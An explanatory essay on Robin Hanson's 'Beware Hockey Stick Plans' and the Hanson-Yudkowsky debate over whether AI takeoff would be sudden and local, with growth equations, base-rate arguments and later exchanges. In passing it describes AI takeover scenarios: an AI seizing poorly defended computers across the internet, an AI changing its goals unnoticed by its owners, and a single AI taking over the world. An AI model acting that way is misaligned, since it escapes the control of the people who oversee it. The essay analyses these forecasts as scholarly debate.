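# Robin Hanson's "Beware Hockey Stick Plans" and the argument over sudden AI takeoff

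## The 2008 debate over how suddenly AI could take off

On 4 December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson published a short blog post called "Beware Hockey Stick Plans". A hockey-stick forecast stays nearly flat and then turns sharply upward, and startup founders like to show them to investors. Hanson thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, was making a forecast of the same shape about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected a "hard" takeoff, which takes minutes to months, rather than a "soft" one, which takes years or decades.

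Hanson taught at George Mason University and had trained as a physicist before turning to social science. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement, where their exchange ran from June to December 2008, according to Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011). The institute later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the debaters' word for a very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself.

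The mechanism behind foom is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one still. According to Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Yudkowsky also held that a cheap AI in somebody's basement, unnoticed and at first not very able, could become powerful enough to take over the world in about a weekend.

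A local takeoff is one in which a single project or AI pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a book passage in which Hanson describes the typical case. A small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software and applies it to its own system. In a worldwide takeoff, by contrast, everyone speeds up more or less together. Hanson himself forecast growth so fast that most economists would find it absurd, but he doubted that it would be local. In November 2008 he estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent.

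### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson cared as much about his method as his conclusion. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he borrowed a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An inside view is a forecast made by reasoning about how the case at hand works, while an outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. These similar cases are the reference class, and how often an outcome has occurred among them is its base rate. Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about superhuman AI took the inside view, and that people forget how fast errors accumulate when they reason through details.

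Hanson chose the great accelerations in history as his reference class. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, divides the past into growth modes, eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. He used population as a stand-in for output in the oldest human era, when about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million people over roughly 2 million years.

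| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed against the mode before | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 |

Each switch between modes took much less time than the economy had needed to double once under the old mode. If another switch resembled the last two, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. (His own figures give a slower range, since fifteen years divided by 250 and by 60 is about three weeks and three months.) If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin doubling yearly within three years of a noticeable break from trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

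Hanson ruled out most possible causes of such a change because of diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort yields less improvement than the one before. Repeated improvements to one part of a tractor help the tractor less and less, and the same is true of one sector of an economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only make the capital used in manufacturing cheaper, and he put that capital at under 10 percent of US output. Labour is different, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. He therefore thought the most likely trigger was a machine that could replace workers, and his own guess was software copies of scanned human brains.

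This reference class has two well-documented transitions, or perhaps four if one adds the arrival of animal brains and of humans. Hanson himself told Yudkowsky there was between a quarter and a half chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. A later critic, in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, grants that the figures show a trend but cannot see what rule of inference would justify extending it.

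Hanson made a separate argument about locality. The first movers in each transition seemed to gain less of an edge than those in the one before. Early life wiped out every trace of its rivals, whereas Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He suggested that ideas now leak to competitors more easily, that trading partners share in a winner's gains, and that fewer generations now fit into each doubling. One reader replied under *Outside View of Singularity* that AI might break this pattern, since a firm that keeps its code on its own servers is harder to copy than farmers and mill owners were. That seems a fair objection to the leakage argument, but it weakens the trade argument less, unless the AI can do without suppliers and customers altogether.

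### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?", dated 12 November, turned to a smaller scale and asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists reviewing a business plan. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that can improve one another: tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and so on back to A. It plans to spend millions driving this cycle, keep the main improvements to itself, and enter the wider market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson noted that such cycles of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. The possible payoff was so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so he asked readers what would persuade them that the chance was even that big.

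Yudkowsky answered that the innovation would have to look clearly bigger than farming. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, since people who really expected to take over the world would hardly talk that way.

Hanson then gave a strong real-world example of a team with a head start on a self-improving technology. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools in an unusually tight loop. He assembled a skilled team around that plan, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. Yet, as Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams* (2008), Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands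 of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, and he questioned why the story would be more plausible with an AI in place of Engelbart's team.

Engelbart is one case, and Hanson picked it, so it can't supply a base rate. But it shows that a technology can spread everywhere and change the world while the team that had it first gains almost nothing from its lead.

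Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. In the posts and comments that he and Hanson reprint, he attributed Engelbart's failure to a weak feedback loop, in which better tools help people invent more tools but don't improve the human brain doing the inventing. An AI that rewrote its own design would be improving the inventor. He conceded that the outside view beats the inside view for ordinary projects, where people are often too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. But he thought that for something truly new, the outside view led to arguments about which cases count as similar. In those cases he favored a "weak inside view", which means looking at the causes and drawing only rough conclusions where the support strongly favors one side. His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, so if minds running a million times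 faster replaced them, progress should speed up, regardless of the past rate.

Hanson was unmoved. Economists had tested their concepts of growth on many cases over decades, he said, and Yudkowsky had made up his own.

### "Hard Takeoff" and the keyhole

Yudkowsky set out his causal story most fully in "Hard Takeoff", a post from the start of December. It begins with two equations. Let y be the amount of improvement so far, t the time, and m a constant rate of return. A constant investment, like a bond whose interest the owner spends, gives

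y = m·t

which is a straight line. If the returns go back into the investment, growth depends on what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m·y

The solution is compound interest, in which y grows in proportion to e^(m·t). If m is 0.1 a year, a century of constant investment adds 10 units, while a century of reinvestment multiplies the starting stock by e^10, or about 22,000.

Yudkowsky argued that, until now, whatever did the improving had itself stayed nearly constant. Evolution put steady pressure on brains, and brains of a fixed design improved technology. A self-rewriting AI would improve itself at several levels at once, because better algorithms would make it better at finding algorithms. He expected this feedback either to die out quickly or to produce explosive growth. A soft takeoff would require diminishing returns to offset the AI's growing ability almost exactly at every stage.

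He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom may set off others. If every improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, one improvement yields ten in total, counting itself, and then the process stops. Raising the average only slightly, to 1.1, makes the number of improvements grow without limit.

But these equations don't rule out a soft takeoff by themselves, because growth can continue without being fast. A ratio of 1.1 gives a slow takeoff if each round of improvements takes five years. Likewise, dy/dt = m·y allows any doubling time, from ten hours to ten years. Yudkowsky needs the further claim that m won't stay constant once the AI is working on the things that determine it.

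He offered reasons to expect jumps, some of which don't depend on recursion. Humans far outstrip chimpanzees with a fairly similar brain, which he took as a light suggestion that small changes in design can bring large gains in power. An AI that would need fifty years to complete its planned upgrades might seize poorly defended computers across the internet or rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times better at improving things, it would still speed up considerably. Processors in 2008 took 2 billion steps a second while neurons fired perhaps 100 times, so the right software might get much more speed out of existing hardware. He expected the real foom to start when the AI could do AI research as human researchers do.

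Yudkowsky declined to calculate a trajectory because so many bumps and windfalls were in play. A reader asked how he could know that the curve would miss the soft range if he couldn't predict it. He replied with an analogy to astronomers, who may not be able to say exactly where an asteroid will go but can still estimate the size of the keyhole, the small patch of space it must pass through to hit Earth. His whole analysis, he wrote, came down to saying that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". According to this keyhole argument, self-improvement will either stall or explode, because few growth curves unfold at a pace humans can follow. Hanson argued against it in his hockey-stick post.

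Yudkowsky put numbers on the keyhole five days after that post, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). Take an AI running on 2 GHz processor cores, each of which performs 2 × 10^9 operations per second, one after another. If it fooms at all, he wrote, it will probably need fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, since the region between is not a wide target. The conversion to calendar time is simple:

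10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 5 × 10^5 seconds, or about six days

10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 160 years

Yudkowsky concluded that the takeoff would last either less than a week or more than a century, and that in the second case some faster AI would overtake the slow one. He called this an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to a small set of outcomes. His example was a man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery because he would either win or not.

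The calculation assumes that no part of a logarithmic time scale is favoured, so a takeoff is as likely to last between one and ten days as between ten and a hundred. Yudkowsky pictured the scale as running from the Planck time, a tiny unit of time used in physics, to the age of the universe. That is about 61 factors of ten, of which the keyhole covers four, or roughly 7 percent. But nobody was seriously proposing a takeoff that lasted a trillionth of a second or a billion years. If the scale runs from an hour to ten thousand years, it has about eight factors of ten, and the keyhole covers half of them.

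Takeoff durations also have no known set of equally likely possibilities, as a lottery does by design. One reader objected under the post that because people would build the first such AI, the climb to genius level might run at human speed, even if later progress did not. Yudkowsky himself called the calculation "a pretty naive version" of the timescale argument. Economists have since tried to improve on it with explicit growth models, in which the answer depends on how steeply returns to research diminish.

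## Hanson's post of 4 December 2008 and Yudkowsky's replies

Hanson's post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint with part of its comment thread, is only a few paragraphs long. He opens with Yudkowsky's remark that the AI will miss the human-timescale keyhole. He follows it with advice from a 2005 magazine article by Michael Copeland: founders should keep market projections conservative, admit if they can't yet calculate the size of their market, and leave out the "ridiculous hockey-stick estimates", which only hurt their credibility.

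### The imagined pitch

Hanson then imagines a company that defends its hockey stick with mathematics. Its analysts have built many models of demand for the product, with varied structures and parameter values, assuming only that demand never shrinks and never exceeds world output. Almost all the models fall into two classes. In the slow class, demand grows much more slowly than the interest rate, and investors lose most of their million dollars. In the fast class, it grows much faster, and profits soon reach billions. The company concludes that it is a great investment even if the fast class has only a 0.1 percent chance of being right.

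Like the keyhole argument, this leaves little room between a stall and an explosion. Hanson answers that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. He writes that investors are right to doubt hockey-stick forecasts, even if those forecasts "in some sense occupy half of an abstract model space".

The share of fast models, "half" here, depends on which growth rates the analysts choose to try. Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent. If the analysts spread their growth rates evenly between 0 and 10 percent a year, half of their models have growth above the interest rate. If they spread them evenly between 0 and 100 percent, 95 percent of the models do, even though the product is the same and nobody has learned anything about its customers.

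Putting numbers into the pitch shows how much hangs on the probability. Take the profit to be $2 billion:

0.1% × $2 billion = $2 million

0.001% × $2 billion = $20,000

If the venture has a one in 1,000 chance of success, it is worth twice its million-dollar cost, but at one in 100,000 it is worth only 2 percent of the cost. It breaks even at one in 2,000, and an investor can't learn from the company's models whether the venture's odds are better than that. A record of how earlier investments turned out would at least give a starting point.

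By the same calculation, the one-in-100,000 venture would be worth $20 million if the payoff were $2 trillion, and a sensible investor would look at it closely. Hanson had granted this when he discussed UberTool. His post gives a reason to assign a sudden takeoff a low probability, but someone could accept all of it and still think the danger deserved a good deal of work.

### Hanson's evidence about growth

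Besides startups, Hanson uses nations and species as reference classes. Nations and species can also have very complex dynamics, he writes, yet few ever grow a thousandfold or have long periods of accelerating growth. He adds that the "vast silent universe" suggests explosive growth is rare, presumably because a civilisation that had grown that way would be easy to see. The silence is weak evidence, since the universe would be just as silent if intelligent life hardly ever arose.

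In a follow-up post on 10 December, Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario needed growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky thought this was far too much for the crucial stretch. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson explained that he was counting total capacity to do things, much as one counts economic output. The world has about ten orders of magnitude of humans, so an AI that could take it over would have to be roughly that much bigger than one person, and it would presumably start out smaller than one. But even Yudkowsky's range runs from a hundredfold to a millionfold, and a thousandfold gain, which few nations or species manage, is towards its lower end.

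Hanson next disputes the idea that recursion makes AI special. He takes recursion to mean that, all else equal, one kind of growth makes other kinds easier, and he points out that standard growth theory includes many such effects. More people means more inventors. Cheaper transport lets industries serve larger regions and gain from scale, tougher equipment opens up new places to farm and mine, and cheaper information storage lets firms study more of what they do. Economies have long had loops like these without explosive growth. Hanson also gives little weight to a convincing account of the mechanism, because new ventures "rarely lack for coherent stories" to justify their forecasts.

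In his last paragraph, Hanson concedes that human history as a whole is strong evidence that growth can keep accelerating. Most of that acceleration came in three sudden jumps between growth modes, so he expects sudden jumps in future as well. He also expects them to be worldwide, unless new barriers to sharing information are more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees than like the ones farmers and industrialists faced. His forecast of a world economy that doubles within weeks or months is also a hockey stick, but it applies to the whole economy.

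### Microsoft, Google and low-hanging fruit

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, agreeing that the vast majority of AIs won't have hockey-stick growth. He wrote that a good AI design appears to be even harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But he argued that because Microsoft and Google exist, there can't be a universal law of diminishing returns that forbids such growth, no matter how many dot-com companies made stupid claims. He added that many people also wrongly claim to have the true design for AI, but their being wrong doesn't make the problem any harder.

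Hanson answered, "I'm not saying nothing ever explodes". His point was that being able to find models with an explosion in them is little guide to whether one will happen. He was right about this. Microsoft's success shows that such growth is possible, but the investor in Hanson's story wanted to know how often it occurs.

Yudkowsky could have made more of his concession, though. An investor has to pick which venture to back, but any AI that takes off would affect the whole world. If each serious attempt had one chance in a thousand of succeeding, and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 63 percent. At one chance in 100,000, it would be about 1 percent. So a low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if it is very low or if few people try.

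It also isn't obvious which attempts to count. Yudkowsky's forecast concerned an AI that could do AI research as well as human researchers, and in 2008 nobody had built one. The failures of earlier AI projects are good evidence of how hard it is to reach that point, but much poorer evidence of what happens afterwards. A physicist who has measured the chain reaction in a uranium pile doesn't need to know how most piles behave. Yudkowsky's argument was weaker because nobody had made the equivalent measurement for AI.

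Yudkowsky did think he had some evidence. In one of his statements of the keyhole argument, collected on the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, he wanted to say that "observed history to date" ruled out the curves a soft takeoff would need, apart from some small loopholes. Hanson's imagined company has no such evidence, so the parody is a little unfair. The history Yudkowsky had in mind was largely evolutionary. Elsewhere in the debate, he argued that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and that natural selection on brain-related genes was nowhere near a thousand times stronger in the human line. So evolution doesn't seem to have run into sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this.

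The main dispute in the comment thread was also about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky attributed them, in human economies, to poor incentives, the difficulty of running large organisations, interference by regulators, and governments that raise taxes when things are going well. He didn't think these causes would apply to a single mind, and he asked what argument there was for a more basic limit. Hanson cited low-hanging fruit, meaning that people make the easiest improvements first, so the ones that remain are harder. This would apply even to an AI working alone on its own code.

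Yudkowsky's best response came under the post of 10 December. He claimed that diminishing returns in the design of minds set in only some way past human intelligence. He said there was nothing privileged about the human level, and that human thinking had many visible flaws. He saw at least three orders of magnitude of speedup on the cognitive part of scientific work alone, because scientists spend so little of their time on key insights and so much on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom. Hanson was unpersuaded, and replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

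Hanson's objection seems right as far as it goes. The flaws give a reason to think that better minds are possible, but the speed of a takeoff depends on how fast someone, or something, can find the fixes. On 7 December, Hanson had imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so gave it just enough extra ability to find the next. Twenty doublings make a factor of about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky therefore needed a longer or more powerful series of insights. Hanson had looked at AI research and seen endless variations on a few recycled ideas, and he asked what evidence there was for such a series.

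### "Sustained Strong Recursion"

The comment thread ended in a disagreement about the word "recursive". Yudkowsky said that a recursive process has a new feedback loop, in which the final output of a chain of improvements redesigns whatever does the improving near the start of the chain. His example was that evolution had made minds, and now minds would make minds. Hanson replied that his economic examples had new loops too. Better transport, for instance, widens trade, which allows a more specialised economy, including specialists who improve transport.

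Yudkowsky returned to recursion the next day in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He adapts the bond example from "Hard Takeoff" to a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The friend has used past earnings to raise future earnings, which sounds recursive, but total earnings after t years only rise from 100,000·t dollars to 100,500·t.

Now let the friend own $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest and reinvest 80 percent of the interest. The holdings y then compound at 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 a year:

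y = $100,000 · e^(0.04t)

This doubles about every 17 years. To tell the cases apart, Yudkowsky imagines $10,000 falling out of the sky. The money makes no lasting difference to someone who buys a fixed $100 of bonds every year, but someone who invests half of any money they find will earn more from then on. A person who reinvests only 0.1 percent of their earnings has a real feedback loop, but it is too weak to matter for a long time. A self-optimising compiler translates other programs into efficient machine code and can do the same to itself. Yudkowsky compares it to the single bond because it speeds itself up once and then can make no further improvement.

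Yudkowsky applied the test to Intel because a commenter, Tim Tyler, kept telling him that chip engineers already use computers and that Moore's Law is therefore already recursive. He imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed without learning how to build them. He guessed that neither would change much. Chips might double in power every nineteen or seventeen months instead of every eighteen.

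Then he puts the engineers inside the computers. They are now software copies of human minds, running on the chips that they design, and so is the rest of the population. Robots and sensors speed up at the same pace, and the technology hasn't hit physical limits. In the ordinary world, with suitable units, computing speed s rises with calendar time t as

s = e^t

Yudkowsky supposes that progress really depends on how much time the researchers spend working, as they experience it. Call that y. When the researchers run at speed s, their experienced time passes s times as fast as the calendar, so

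dy/dt = s = e^y

with the solution

y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. The reason is easier to see in months. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The next also takes 18 months of the engineers' time, but they now live twice as fast, so only 9 months pass on the calendar. The one after that takes 4.5, and

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36

An unlimited number of doublings would fit into three years. (This count holds the engineers' speed fixed until each doubling is complete. The equation speeds them up continuously and gets to infinity in about 26 months.)

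Yudkowsky acknowledged that nothing physical does this. If chips stagnated for ten years before the next breakthrough, engineers running at 64 times human speed would still have to live through those ten years, though they would pass in about eight calendar weeks. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He also didn't find it very interesting, because its minds are only faster and he cared about smarter ones. He meant it to show how much a strong, sustained feedback loop changes the shape of a curve. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would raise their growth rate 64-fold, whereas he thought the same chips would barely affect the real Intel's.

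In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Jed Harris, who had run an AI lab in Intel's process engineering group, called that claim about the real Intel incorrect. He said that more computing power sped up progress, probably roughly linearly, because engineers depended on simulations to design and shrink their chips. He guessed that with computers from ten years ahead, design cycles would run hundreds of times faster. Work on the manufacturing process would speed up much less, since much of it required physical experiments. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea that Intel relied so heavily on physics simulations.

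The correction helps Hanson's case more than Yudkowsky's. If Intel already had a strong loop from chips to better chips, that loop had run for years and produced steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. Yudkowsky could still answer, as he had about Engelbart, that the engineers' brains had stayed the same. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much the work had been limited by brains and how much by experiments and factories. Another commenter wondered how much of Moore's Law came from the growing number of people working on chips. If the industry needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace, Yudkowsky was wrong to treat progress as a simple function of time spent, and a fixed staff running faster would gain less from the speedup than his equation suggests.

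### Hanson's objections to the model

Hanson's main complaint was that Yudkowsky used "recursive" to mean both accelerating growth and a loop of factors that encourage one another. He argued that nobody yet knew whether sped-up researchers working on speed would be recursive in the first sense, or whether a loop in the second sense would accelerate, and he had already given examples of loops that don't. He also objected that the model was extremely stark and left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models. A few days later he noted that Intel trades off its workers' speed against their salaries and experience, so a model in which only speed counts misses a great deal.

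Yudkowsky had answered part of this in an earlier thread. He argued that if a company gets chips that are a hundred times faster, it can run its researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or mix the two. It will choose the best mix, so the effect must be at least as large as a hundredfold speedup. This deals well with the number of researchers, but not with factories, materials and experiments, which he had simply assumed would speed up along with everything else. On 7 December Hanson wrote that dozens of factors usually grow together, some of them in loops, and that the result is nearly always ordinary exponential growth. If you pick two factors that speed each other up and leave out the rest, "your math can suggest accelerating growth to infinity". For a real foom, the loop would have to be much stronger than everything that dampens it.

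Yudkowsky defined recursion as changing a model so that a curve that depended on time, F(t), depends instead on its own accumulated output, giving dy/dt = F(y). He said this was different from both accelerating growth and a loop of growth factors. He gave the exponential and the square as examples, and the other rows here follow from the same rule.

| Speed of progress without feedback | With feedback | What happens |
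|---|---|---|
| e^t | dy/dt = e^y | reaches infinity in a finite time |
| t² | dy/dt = y² | reaches infinity in a finite time |
| t | dy/dt = y | steady exponential growth |
| √t | dy/dt = √y | y grows as t²/4, each doubling slower than the last |
| constant | dy/dt = constant | a straight line |

He conceded that the change doesn't always produce a hockey stick. A process whose output is flat or bounded can get stuck for a billion years. If returns are sublinear, meaning that output grows less than in proportion to input, "the recursified version will be slower than the original".

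Taken literally, this concedes too much. In the square-root row, speed without feedback reaches 10 after 100 units of time. With feedback, y reaches 2,500 and speed reaches 50, so after a slow start the recursive version is well ahead. Sublinear returns remove only the explosion. This matters for the keyhole because in dy/dt = y^a, every value of a between zero and one, not just the square root, gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes. The equation doesn't establish a soft takeoff either, since it leaves open the constants that determine whether that growth takes weeks or centuries. But the middle ground is a whole range of values, and Yudkowsky needed evidence that AI research falls outside it.

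Yudkowsky had proposed asking whether much better or worse computers would change Intel's progress tremendously or only by a fraction. In his last comment, Hanson asked where "fractional" ended and "tremendous" began. He could see how to define that boundary in a very simple model but not in a realistic one.

On 11 December, a week after the hockey-stick post, Yudkowsky loosened his claim about speed in a list of his positions. He still called the range between a week and a century a narrow window, but added that the core of his argument didn't need a one-week takeoff and would still hold if takeoff took two years. Two years is about 10^17 sequential operations on his 2 GHz processors, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Hanson responded that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure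 for two years would be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

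## How the argument was carried on, 2009 to 2023

Hanson's post drew little further discussion. In 2012 the forum LessWrong reran the posts from the debate so that newer readers could comment on them, but nobody commented on Hanson's. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Beware Hockey Stick Plans*, summarised his argument that models with hockey-stick growth have "almost never come true", so some part of the reasoning is probably wrong.

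The form of the argument lasted, which was to judge a forecast of explosive growth by how often similar forecasts have come true. In the LessWrong thread *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, for example, a commenter attributed the disagreement over AI catastrophe to Hanson's taking the outside view while others took the inside view. This may not be due to the hockey-stick post, since Hanson had been making outside-view arguments about AI since June 2008.

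### The quarrel over the outside view

In 2010 Yudkowsky complained on LessWrong that people were using the outside view to end conversations. He accepted the experiments that supported it. People who described exactly how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they knew was usual for them. Yudkowsky thought it made sense to rely on the record alone in cases like these, because the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other, and similar forces are at work in all of them.

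Yudkowsky didn't think self-improving AI belonged with any group of similar past cases. Hanson had compared it to farming and industry, and another LessWrong user had compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, where anyone who predicted more of the same would have been badly wrong. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a class that gives the answer it already favoured.

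Startups are a better reference class than growth modes by Yudkowsky's own test, because investors can learn from thousands of startups, while history has only three or four great accelerations. But it is hard to show that an AI doing AI research belongs in the same class as startups.

Hanson replied that it was unfair to say he wanted to end the argument, since he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case and had offered much more than one projection from past growth. He also saw inside and outside views as a continuum. Outside views rely on surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views rely on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He cared about how well grounded the concepts were. Yudkowsky allowed that Hanson didn't usually try to halt the conversation, but pointed to a 2008 passage in which Hanson had told readers to "expect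 to hear excuses" for treating AI as an exception. Both had a point. Hanson had argued about mechanisms for weeks, but that passage does make any appeal to a mechanism look like an excuse.

One commenter cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that simple statistical models generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs. This is evidence for outside views on questions much messier than homework. Yudkowsky answered that such experts had dreadful incentives, and he suspected that people might have built the models after the fact. Another reader suggested collecting past disputes where one side relied on a loose comparison of this kind, and counting how often that side was right.

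### The Lucas critique

Three years later, in a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky stated his objection to the outside view better, using an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. As Yudkowsky explains, economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers adjusted their expectations and the curve shifted. Lucas argued that a past regularity can fail once a policy changes the behaviour behind it, so forecasters should model what stays the same under the new policy, such as people's preferences and the technology they have.

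Yudkowsky applied this to the record of technological growth, all of which comes from a world where human brains did the inventing. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's Law should keep to its old pace after computers had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards because the trend depends on how fast the engineers are, as he had argued in 2008.

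This is a good reason not to treat a trend as fixed, but it doesn't establish what the new trend will be. That depends on how much progress extra thinking can produce. The critique is also weaker before AIs do much of the research, because human teams in fairly ordinary companies are making the attempts, and the record of such teams is still informative.

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it was to improve a general AI by adding resources or better algorithms. He also granted that curves that are hard to observe leave "a great deal of room for things to go wrong", and that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions. His evidence was mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in its rating, yet better software had exceeded the rating of IBM's Deep Blue by about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. He suspected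 that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment was producing roughly constant progress.

He warned against treating these cases as draws from a "Curve Type Barrel" and betting on the most common shape, because each curve had its own causes. That is a strong reply to Hanson's use of nations and species in the hockey-stick post, but a weaker one to his use of startups. Founders' projections fail partly because founders judge their own stories badly, and someone with a theory of AI can be overconfident in the same way.

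The paper also returns to nuclear chain reactions. In the first artificial one, in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled only every two minutes, because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi's team let it run for 28 minutes and shut it down. Yudkowsky argued that Fermi understood the physics well enough to do this, and that nobody understands AI that well. But the example also shows that people who understand a process can make it grow at a human pace on purpose.

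Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky describes a scenario of "gradual, continuous increase" in economic growth and attributes the rough view behind it to Hanson, noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed this. The label is misleading, because the paper itself quotes Hanson's 2008 forecast, in which he wrote that earlier growth modes appeared "with little warning" and that the next transition would take a few years at most. A reader of the 2010 post thought that an economy doubling every week or two would count as a foom, and suggested that the two men really disagreed about whether the foom would be local.

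### Hanson from 2014 to 2023

In 2014 Hanson answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". He accepted that machines would eventually beat people at nearly every mental task, but still saw no good reason to expect a sudden local takeoff.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in 2017, over DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero. It learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and in three days it surpassed what people had learned in centuries of play. Hanson had long argued that a capable AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge, which would make it hard for one project to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero did not fit this picture at all, since it played better than people without using their knowledge of the game. Hanson called it very small evidence, because he had always allowed that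 narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. Yudkowsky had also anticipated the objection that Go lets a program generate endless practice games with a clear winner. He answered that people had played the same closed game and still needed centuries.

Hanson increasingly framed the question in terms of "lumpiness", the extent to which progress comes in a few big jumps rather than many small steps. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed him for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act.

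*What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette in April 2023, is Hanson's fullest later version of the base-rate argument. He gave foom a probability of much less than one percent because it required too many assumptions that were unlikely given past experience with related systems. He wrote that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that a single project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features must be rarer still. The AI would also have to become an agent and change its goals radically without its owners noticing.

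How much rarer the combination is depends on how closely the three features are correlated. Suppose one technology in ten has each feature. If the features are independent, one in 1,000 has all three. But if half of the lumpy technologies are also broad, and projects keep half of those secret, the figure is one in 40. One reader of the article made roughly this objection, suspecting that lumpiness and breadth were closely correlated because an ability to self-improve would produce fast progress. Hanson's conclusion that the combination is rarer than any one feature holds in both cases, but the estimate of "much less than one percent" needs further support.

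### Christiano and the question of warning

By 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano had proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the normal 3 or 4 percent, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 percent until an AI killed everyone, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from having much effect on the economy.

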